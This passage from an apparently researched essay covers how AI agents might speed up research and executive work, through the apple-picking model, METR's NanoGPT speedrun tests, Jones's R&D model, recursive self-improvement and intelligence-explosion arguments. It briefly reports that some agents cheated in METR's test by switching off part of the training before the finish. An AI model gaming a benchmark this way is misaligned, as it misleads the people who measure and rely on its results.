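When results can't be checked quickly, agents can shift the bottleneck from producing research to reviewing it. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field in optimisation theory and physical science, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents produced a large collection of notes, draft papers and proofs. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

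### Picking the easy gains first

A burst of results from agents could also give a misleading idea of what they will achieve later. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the improvements that researchers might find to apples on a tree. A robot picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches, while a person costs more per apple but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

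λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do, with r_H = 0.1 and r_A = 1 per $10,000 spent.

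| Amount spent | Picked by people alone | Picked by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 19% |
| $34,000 | 29% | 29% |
| $100,000 | 63% | 30% |

After the first $10,000 of spending, agents appear twice as productive as people. With these numbers, the best plan is to spend the first $13,500 on agents and the rest on people. The agents provide a one-time gain. Once they stop, people still pick about 10% of the remaining apples for each further $10,000 spent, the same proportion as if the agents had never worked. Running the same agent again finds very little, so two agents are less useful than two people.

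A stronger AI model can solve harder problems, which produces another jump. If companies release new models often enough, the jumps can look like steady progress. This account also leaves out the help AI gives people, which may be the larger effect for now.

Some evidence fits this picture. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, together cutting training time by around 11%, but most were small adjustments. Cunningham and Shetty also quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the problems Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped solve about 50 and roughly 600 remained. Tao thought the next big advance in models might solve a few more. OpenAI's October release could be an advance of this kind, though much larger than he suggested. A single release can't show whether progress will slow again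 afterwards.

METR, where Cunningham and Shetty work, estimated the cost of such gains using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for a 1% speed-up, and most of that time went into ideas that failed.

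METR then had six AI models try to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought about 4%. The budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement, which METR calls the expenditure horizon, ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the models. Below that budget, the agent achieves more than people would for the same money, but METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the contest.

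The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to include in principle, though he described most of them as adjustments to settings. Some agents also cheated, for example by switching off part of the training just before the finish. METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain, and it did not test the newest models. The task was also harder because the agents started from a record for which contributors had already found most of the easy improvements. This is a fair test of whether agents can improve on the best existing work, but it would understate what they could do on a problem that few people have worked on.

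### Choosing which experiment to run

Making harder discoveries depends partly on research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running before anyone knows the results. Companies still seem to leave this judgment to people. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment from early 2026 that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

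Kanke gave seven recent papers about language processing to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, forecast whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them. It did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Another agent then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

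The auditors and other AI judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of. Of all the experiments the models carried out, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. The models often had the same idea. For one paper, the four larger models all began with the same check of a mathematical argument, whether they worked alone or as a team.

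The models' rankings of their experiments added little. The experiment a model ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment it had written first worked about as well. The models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank the list in roughly the order they had written it.

The forecasts were somewhat better. Kanke measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (lower is better). The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers had passed. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the list of experiments, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments, so the agents' own reading and searching had not measurably improved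 their forecasts.

AI models made all of these judgements, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. The auditors knew the experiments' results, which may have led them to place more value on experiments with clear results. Kanke did not compare the models with human researchers, so the models' taste could be worse than an expert's or about the same.

Poor ranking did little harm in this test because a laboratory could afford to run all five of a single agent's experiments, which cost about $15 in total, including the work of designing them. A laboratory that can afford only one large training run or one clinical trial has to pick the right experiment beforehand.

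## How far faster research work speeds up progress

A research project has many steps, and AI has sped up some of them far more than others. How much sooner the project finishes depends on how long those steps used to take. If AI makes a share s of the work g times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, 50 of them for writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed 2. If AI instead makes 80 of the 100 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6.

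Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. In the last case, doubling the AI's speed again would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2, while extending the same AI to 90 of the 100 days of work would raise it to 5.3. A fourfold gain, like the one Anthropic's researchers reported, doubles the overall speed only if it covers two thirds of the work.

The formula assumes that a team goes through the same steps as before, but people adapt. An engineer whose simulations now take almost no time can simulate a thousand designs and build only the best, so fewer expensive prototypes fail.

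### Benjamin Jones's model

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that can adapt in this way. It has a fixed budget and wants to improve some outcome Z, such as survival from a particular cancer. Its research consists of many tasks, and it gives each one to people or to machines, whichever is cheaper. "Machines" include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The outcome improves at the rate

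dZ/dt = ζ · Z^φ · (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is how much of a task gets done and ζ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether past progress makes the next advance easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). The exponent θ, which Jones takes to be negative, sets the strength of the bottlenecks.

θ does this by changing the kind of average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one of them to 100. The ordinary average (θ = 1) rises to 50.5. The harmonic average (θ = −1), which is also the one behind Amdahl's law, rises only to 1.98 and can never pass 2. Jones cites estimates that he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median θ was about −1. They based those estimates on differences among the people doing the research, so it is less certain that the same value applies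 to machines. Jones also points to his own field. His computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

Solving the model shows how much faster progress becomes when AI improves:

speed-up = [ρ·(1 − x) + m^(−b)·x·(1 − ρ·(1 − γ))/γ]^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

At the start, machines do a share γ of the tasks and account for a share x of the spending. They then become m times as productive and take over some of the people's tasks, leaving people with a fraction ρ of their original tasks. Jones's examples use θ = −1, γ = 1/2 and x = 1/3. This value of x is roughly the share of American research spending that doesn't go on labour.

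| What changes | Rate of progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at their present tasks | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for the half of machine tasks that AI can do | 1.44 |
| Machines take over every human task but get no better | 2.25 |
| Machines take over 25% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 4 |
| Machines take over 90% of human tasks and become infinitely productive | 225 |

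The simple formula would give only 1.5 for the first row, because it assumes a third of the work disappears and nothing else changes. Jones's laboratory also moves the money it saves to the remaining tasks, which raises their output by another factor of 1.5.

He uses the model to work out what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in 2024 called the "marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei wanted to know how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else holds progress back once intelligence is plentiful. In the model, the return to a small improvement in machines equals their share of research spending. If that share is one third, making machines 10% better speeds up progress by about 3%, and the return falls as machines improve further.

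Speeding up progress tenfold therefore depends mainly on how many tasks AI can take over. With θ = −1, it is impossible until AI does about half of what human researchers do now, however capable the AI is. If AI does 60% of that work, it would have to become about 100 times as productive, and at 80% only about ten times. Pure mathematics and software design might reach those shares because nearly all the work is thinking. Drug development and particle physics probably would not, because much of their work is experimental.

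One weakness of the model is its fixed list of tasks. A better theory can make an experiment unnecessary, and a very capable AI might find many such shortcuts. New tools can also create new work for people. In a discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall notes that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the research.

Gains much smaller than a tenfold acceleration would still matter. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, instead of about 15 times as high at the old rate.

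### Experiments, trials and permits

Jones is more optimistic about AI's ability to have good ideas. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), he compares research to walking down a corridor of closed doors, most of which open onto broom closets. Human experts mostly try the doors near their own field. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed about ten times as many stable materials as were known before, which is like labelling many doors at once. But someone still has to make each material, measure its properties and find a use for it.

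How long some of these steps take doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Cells need time to divide, and a trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, and AI removes three years of laboratory work but none of the nine years of trials, manufacturing and approval. The drug then arrives only 1.33 times as fast. Drug research has shown no clear shift so far after AlphaFold, which fits this pattern, though it is too early to tell.

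AI could still make these slow steps more productive. If it chose better molecules, and two in ten passed their trials instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs. Each drug would take just as long, but research productivity at that stage would double. Regulators could also shorten trials by accepting simulations or earlier signs of benefit as evidence, but that requires enough experience to know when such evidence is reliable.

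Similar bottlenecks exist across the economy, because fast progress in software doesn't build houses or look after patients. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slow tasks "weak links" because they limit total output even when output from other tasks is unlimited. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have had almost no productivity growth up to 2023, even if the machines they already had kept improving.

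They then simulate a future in which automation spreads through both research and ordinary production. Growth speeds up very slowly at first, but it keeps speeding up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. In one version growth eventually becomes explosive, while in another people keep a few tasks forever and growth falls back. The two versions look much alike for the first 75 years, so a slow start wouldn't rule out explosive growth later.

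Jones and Tonetti call these numbers "very preliminary", partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast past tasks were automated. They also calibrate the model to that history, so if AI takes over tasks much faster than tractors and computers did, the simulation will show change happening too slowly.

### When AI does the research that improves AI

AI research differs from cancer research in that its product can do more of the same research. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. A standard way to write this is

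dA/dt = c · A^φ · R^λ

- A is the capability of AI, in units such that doubling A doubles the research it can do, and dA/dt is how fast it improves.
- R is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- φ has the same role as in Benjamin Jones's model. It is low when the remaining improvements get harder to find.
- λ is the return to extra effort at any one time. It is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other.

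If a fixed number of people do all the research, R stays constant and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ − 1). That rate falls over time if φ is below 1, so a company has to keep hiring researchers to maintain its pace. If AI does the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). As A increases, the growth rate falls if φ + λ is below 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and rises if it is above 1.

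| φ + λ | Growth rate after A rises tenfold (start = 1) | After A rises a thousandfold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.25 | Growth slows |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | Growth stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | Growth explodes |

In the last row, A becomes infinite in a finite time. If A started by tripling every year, that would happen after about four and a half years. In reality, some limit that the equation leaves out would slow its growth before then, so the equation can show that progress would accelerate, but not how far.

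One such limit is how long each round of improvement takes. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth cannot run to infinity unless the time per round rapidly shrinks to zero. If each generation of AI takes at least three months to train, a year allows at most four generations. If these are two, four, eight and sixteen times as capable as their predecessors, capability rises about a thousandfold in that year, compared with 16-fold if each generation doubled it. Such growth is much faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

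#### What happens if computing power stays fixed

Fixing the number of chips does not stop the loop by itself, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. But these researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose research effort is

R = A^½ · E^½

where E is the computing power available for experiments. If E is fixed, a tenfold rise in A raises research effort only 3.2 times, and growth depends on φ + λ/2. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so growth that would have exploded slows down instead. If experiments are a stricter bottleneck, as with a harmonic average, R approaches a ceiling. Further improvements in AI then add almost nothing to research effort, and growth eventually depends on φ alone.

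Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to the truth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but the results are inconclusive. The answer depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If small experiments reliably predict what will work in a huge model, a company with a fixed number of chips can keep learning.

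New algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful, because some improvements help large models much more than small ones. In an extreme case, a company could keep inventing better methods but get nothing from them until it had built bigger data centres.

In reality, the total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a growth rate of about 3.3-fold a year, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This growth creates a second, slower loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that the two loops reinforce each other and can together offset diminishing returns.

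### Measuring the strength of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) made a rough attempt to measure whether the feedback loop in AI research is already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that progress would accelerate even if the number of people and chips stopped growing. Their main model follows what they call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can cancel out a strong one.

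They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three parts:

1. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, has roughly tripled each year.
2. Research effort, including staff and computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. It has therefore taken a tripling of effort to get a tripling of efficiency.
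3. Judging by how ECI scores rise with computing power, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.

For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort without any new people or chips, or add about 15% more effort for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make research at Anthropic about 15% more productive.

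Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. If AI has since multiplied research effort by four, the figure in Anthropic's staff survey, each point added about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures how much faster people work, which is only part of research effort. If the true multiple were two, the gain would be about 4% per point.

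The loop therefore doesn't seem to be self-sustaining yet, but this conclusion is fragile because the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more than the early ones. If the first ten points raised effort by half and the last six produced the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the last six added about 18%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and using these in their formula instead of the tripling gives very different thresholds.

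| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the paper's choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. A faster rise in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving that fast, each unit of effort is achieving less than the calculation assumes.

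In a note published by METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress. They think none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

#### Short bursts and narrow gains

A loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves it, total efficiency can at most double. Some improvements are also limited in themselves. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary "growth spurts", especially where agents can check their results easily.

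The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI could become much better at finding efficient algorithms, and at similar tasks where a computer can check the results, while improving slowly at medicine or management. AI companies' benchmark scores would then rise extraordinarily fast while the wider economy changed little. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, though a narrow system might discover a new way of learning that helps with everything else.

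### The case for a rapid acceleration

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent case for taking an explosion seriously. It was published in September 2026 by a group of researchers that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. By "explosion" they mean years of progress compressed into months or less, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. They calculate that once AI systems match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even at the current rate of efficiency improvements, this AI workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven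 decades to grow that much.

Amodei has described a similar prospect as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The strongest quantitative evidence for an explosion comes from estimates of r, the returns to research effort. In the notation of the feedback equation, r equals λ/(1 − φ), which is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose central estimates of r for three areas of AI research ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

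Both conditions are hard to meet. Researchers estimated r from years when computing power was also growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to ideas may have come from more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues' data imply a value of about 1, the border between steady and accelerating growth. The evidence cannot reliably distinguish 0.9 from 1.2, even though growth would accelerate only at the higher value.

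Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, sometimes mixed and in places indirect. They accept that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They also agree that the limited data on computing power would rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They have no direct evidence on how much progress would be held back by slow processes such as training runs, which can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after its main training.

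They also don't assume that faster AI research would speed up everything else. Even AI that surpassed people in general might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials would still take time. These delays could make fast progress more dangerous. AI might speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

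Their case depends heavily on how quickly AI is taking over the work. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do AI research projects that last months. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) says he reluctantly came to believe there is a more than 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human help. Some forecasters expect it sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update from the AI Futures Project whose title says the explosion looks likely to happen in 2027.

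### The case against it

The best argument against a rapid acceleration is that coding has already sped up greatly without an obvious change in the pace of progress. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies, and programmers produce several times as much of it as before. If typing code had been the main obstacle, AI research should already be moving several times as fast. But in August 2026 Anthropic, which knows its own progress better than any outsider, did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI.

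If Ramez Naam is right that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real research, forecasts based on those benchmarks will also put full automation too early. His argument is stronger about how well agents perform now than about whether they are improving, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks has been rising fast.

In Benjamin Jones's model, the tasks left to humans might hold back progress for a long time. If θ is −1 and people still have to do half of their present tasks, no amount of intelligence speeds up progress tenfold. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate, because companies hand over the easy ones first. They might include choosing the research question, recognising a promising failure and deciding how to use a huge training run.

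Chan and colleagues answer that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In Jones's example, the limit rises from 4 to 225 as the automated share of human tasks grows from 25% to 90%. Research could therefore seem stuck for years and then speed up suddenly as AI takes over the last few tasks, so past slowness is weaker evidence against a future acceleration than it first appears.

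Limits on chips and data are harder to overcome. Running more chips requires power stations and data centres that have to be physically built, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Many advances that seem to come from better algorithms may come from better training data, and in fields such as biology new data comes from slow experiments. Investors may also stop funding the research. If research budgets have to triple every year to keep progress steady, they will eventually become too large for the economy to support.

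In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. These predictions came before most of the rise in agent use, so they are weak evidence of what the same people would think now.

The bottleneck argument is strongest for sciences that depend on patients, cells and physical equipment. For AI research, the most serious obstacle is computing power for experiments, and there is little evidence on that. The better arguments on both sides would be consistent with rapid progress in software and mathematics but only modest gains in medicine.

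### Measurements that would help settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, it is better to measure how quickly the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls than to count lines of code or the share of work that AI "leads", because both of those would rise under either view. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a yearly gain of threefold would become ninefold. If agents multiplied research output but the yearly gain stayed near threefold, there would probably be a bottleneck. Companies would have to measure this for large models as well as small ones, since some improvements work only at large scale.

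A company could test more directly whether computing power limits research by randomly giving some teams more AI labour and others more chips, then comparing how much they discover. If extra AI labour achieved little without extra chips, a software-only explosion would be much less likely. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

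The link from better AI to more research is the most uncertain, and testing it would require a different kind of trial. A company could randomly give some teams a new model and others its predecessor, then compare how much research they complete. A gain well below 15% per ECI point would support the sceptics, while a gain that rose with each release would support those who expect an acceleration. The threshold would have to come from the same company's data on algorithmic progress and research effort.

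Outsiders can do little of this because they lack basic figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how AI companies divide their research spending between running models, staff and experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report that division, along with the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic improvement.

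For other sciences, Benjamin Jones suggests building benchmarks from all the tasks in a real project. PaperBench, for example, breaks the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks. In 2025, the best AI system could complete 21% of the work. With such a benchmark, researchers could vary how much of each task gets done and estimate θ for that field from how the final result changes.

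## Which parts of an executive's job AI could take over

An executive's job, like a research project, consists of many tasks. A chief executive gathers information, sets strategy, allocates money, hires and supervises people, negotiates, represents the firm and answers for its results. AI is much better suited to some of these tasks than to others, and some of the hardest to hand over take up a large part of an executive's week.

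### How chief executives spend their time

*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) followed 27 chief executives of large companies for three months each. Their assistants recorded the executives' activities in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for nearly 60,000 hours in total. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week.

| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the performance of business units and departments | 25% |
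| Developing people and building relationships | 25% |
| Strategy | 21% |
| Organisational structure and culture | 16% |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 4% |

The executives spent 72% of their working time in meetings, about 37 a week, and 61% of it face to face with other people. They spent about 30% with people outside their company's management, including 5% with the board and only 3% with customers.

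The sample is small and consists of new chief executives who attended a Harvard workshop. The head of a ten-person firm probably spends the week very differently. The figures also describe how people do the job, and an AI system could do it differently. Executives hold review meetings partly because they can't read all the records, so a system that could read them might need far fewer meetings.

### What AI would need for each part

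Gathering information is probably the easiest part to hand over. Suppose 10,000 employees each write 5,000 words a day. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read one day's output, while copies of an AI system could divide it up and finish the same day. The system would need access to the company's records, and employees would have to write them honestly. Porter and Nohria found that some executives walk around factories or visit shops unannounced because they can't learn what is really going on from reports. Employees who know that an AI system reads everything they write may also become more careful about what they write.

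Strategy is harder for AI to take over because nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right, which is also true of choosing a research question. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes strategy as a field where prediction takes judgement rather than deduction. *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that language models excel at strategic tasks to the extent that those tasks rely on well-established, widely available knowledge. If so, they would be better at comparing competitors' prices than at deciding whether to launch a product that nobody has sold before.

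Letting an AI system allocate money is technically simple. A company can give it a budget, access to payments and a spending limit. The main difficulty is that some decisions, such as building a factory, are hard to reverse. Companies can therefore start by handing over small, frequent decisions, such as setting shop prices, which they can correct within minutes, and learn from the mistakes.

An AI system can compare far more job applications than a manager could, but it needs reliable information about people's work to hire and supervise them. Employees also learn what a company values by seeing whom it promotes, and they work harder for someone they trust. The executives in Porter and Nohria's study most regretted not setting higher standards when they chose their senior team. An AI system that supervised only other AI systems would avoid much of this work.

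A negotiator needs the authority to make promises, and the other side has to believe that the company will keep them. An AI system could have that authority, but it has a weakness that human negotiators don't, because a supplier who can rent the same model could practice against it thousands of times and find out what makes it concede.

Representing the firm depends even more on being a person. Employees read meaning into which car the chief executive drives and where he or she eats. Nearly nine in ten of the executives dealt with a crisis, such as a product failure or a cyberattack, during the study. Crises took up only 1% of their time on average, but Porter and Nohria say executives can't delegate the response, because people expect to see the person in charge show concern. AI could draft a statement after a fatal accident, but the families would probably want to hear from a human.

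Someone also has to answer for the results. The risk of losing a job, a bonus or a reputation influences a person's decisions, and it is unclear what would have the same effect on software. The blame would probably fall on whoever chose the system and set its limits, whatever the law says about the system's own responsibility.

### Why firms have managers

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when people could buy and sell every piece of work on the market. He answered that using the market is costly because people have to find each other, bargain and write contracts. A firm avoids some of these costs by letting a manager direct the work. It grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

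AI could lower both the cost of supervising work within a firm and the cost of contracting with outside suppliers. Cheaper supervision would favour larger firms, but an agent that could contact 50 suppliers and agree a contract within an hour would favour smaller ones. Coase's theory doesn't settle which effect would be larger.

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, explains why firms have layers. Experts are scarce, and it is often hard to know in advance who can solve a problem, so it is efficient for workers to learn the common problems and pass the rest up to a specialist. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that early evidence supports many of the theory's main predictions.

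#### AI in the lower or upper layer

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to this theory. Each person in their model has a level of knowledge z, which is the share of problems that person can solve. Workers take the problems they can't solve to a manager, and each request uses up a fraction h of the time it takes to work on a problem. A manager therefore has time to support

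n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z. If h is 0.5 and each worker can solve 60% of problems, a manager can support five workers. A manager who can solve 90% of problems raises the whole team's success rate to 90%, so the five workers solve an average of 4.5 problems. If all six people worked alone, they would solve 3.9.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI turns computing power into agents that all have the same level of knowledge, and any firm can rent them. They assume that these agents are plentiful and human time is scarce. AI's effect then depends on the agents' level of knowledge.

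If an AI knows about as much as a worker, firms use it for routine work. The best managers move to supervising the AI, and some of the more knowledgeable workers become managers to meet the demand. If the AI knows as much as a manager, it answers workers' questions, and the least knowledgeable managers return to routine work.

Solving the model for h = 0.5, with people's knowledge ranging evenly from 0 to 1, gives these earnings, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

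| Problems the person can solve | Earnings without AI | With AI that solves 60% | With AI that solves 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| All | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

People who know exactly as much as the AI always lose, because firms can rent a perfect substitute for them. The most knowledgeable executives gain because they can supervise a large, cheap workforce. They would lose only if the AI could solve every problem.

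The results change if technical limits or laws restrict AI to giving advice. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, because AI helps them without competing for their work, so the gains are spread more evenly. But total output is lower than with AI that can work alone.

Ide and Talamàs cite some evidence that firms already treat AI as a junior worker. Berger and colleagues (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for entry-level office jobs fell while those for executive positions rose. Other economic changes at the time, such as higher interest rates, could explain part of this.

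The model leaves out much of what executives do. Its managers only answer questions, while the executives Porter and Nohria studied spent a quarter of their time on people and relationships. It also ranks all knowledge on one scale, so a person who knows more than the AI can solve everything the AI can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that people's value can depend on how often they succeed where AI fails. If two executives each solve 60% of all problems, the one who solves half of the problems AI gets wrong is worth more than the one who solves a tenth of them.

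### Copying the best manager

No firm in Ide and Talamàs's model uses AI for both workers and managers, because an AI manager would get stuck on the same problems as its AI workers. *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a firm that does use AI for both. Patel assumes that AI can already do basically anything a person can, and he is only "25% sure" that his account is roughly right.

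Patel argues that people underestimate AI firms because they focus on how clever each system will be and forget that software can be copied. A company with one excellent digital manager could run as many copies as it could afford. Google, for example, could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, its chief executive. The copies could review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation, so the company could supervise work at every level according to a single plan. It could also copy whole teams that worked well together.

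The copies would pass on what they learned to a central system, which would have far more information about the company than any human chief executive could. Patel thinks it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for this system, because a single strategic decision can be worth billions. A successful AI firm could then reproduce by copying itself into a new industry. Human firms struggle to reproduce because their skills and culture depend on particular people.

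The central system would have more computing power and more information than the copies below it, so it could solve problems that they couldn't. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI managers are useless to AI workers because they lack this advantage. Ide and Talamàs also find that weaker and stronger AI can coexist if the weaker kind needs much less computing power.

#### Copies share the same errors

Copying a good manager also copies that manager's mistakes. Suppose each of 30,000 managers at a company has a 1% chance of misjudging a new kind of contract. If they judge independently, about 300 will get it wrong. If they are identical copies with the same information, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but 30,000 managers making the same mistake could ruin the company.

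Asking more copies for a second opinion helps little. If n forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them leaves a share

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

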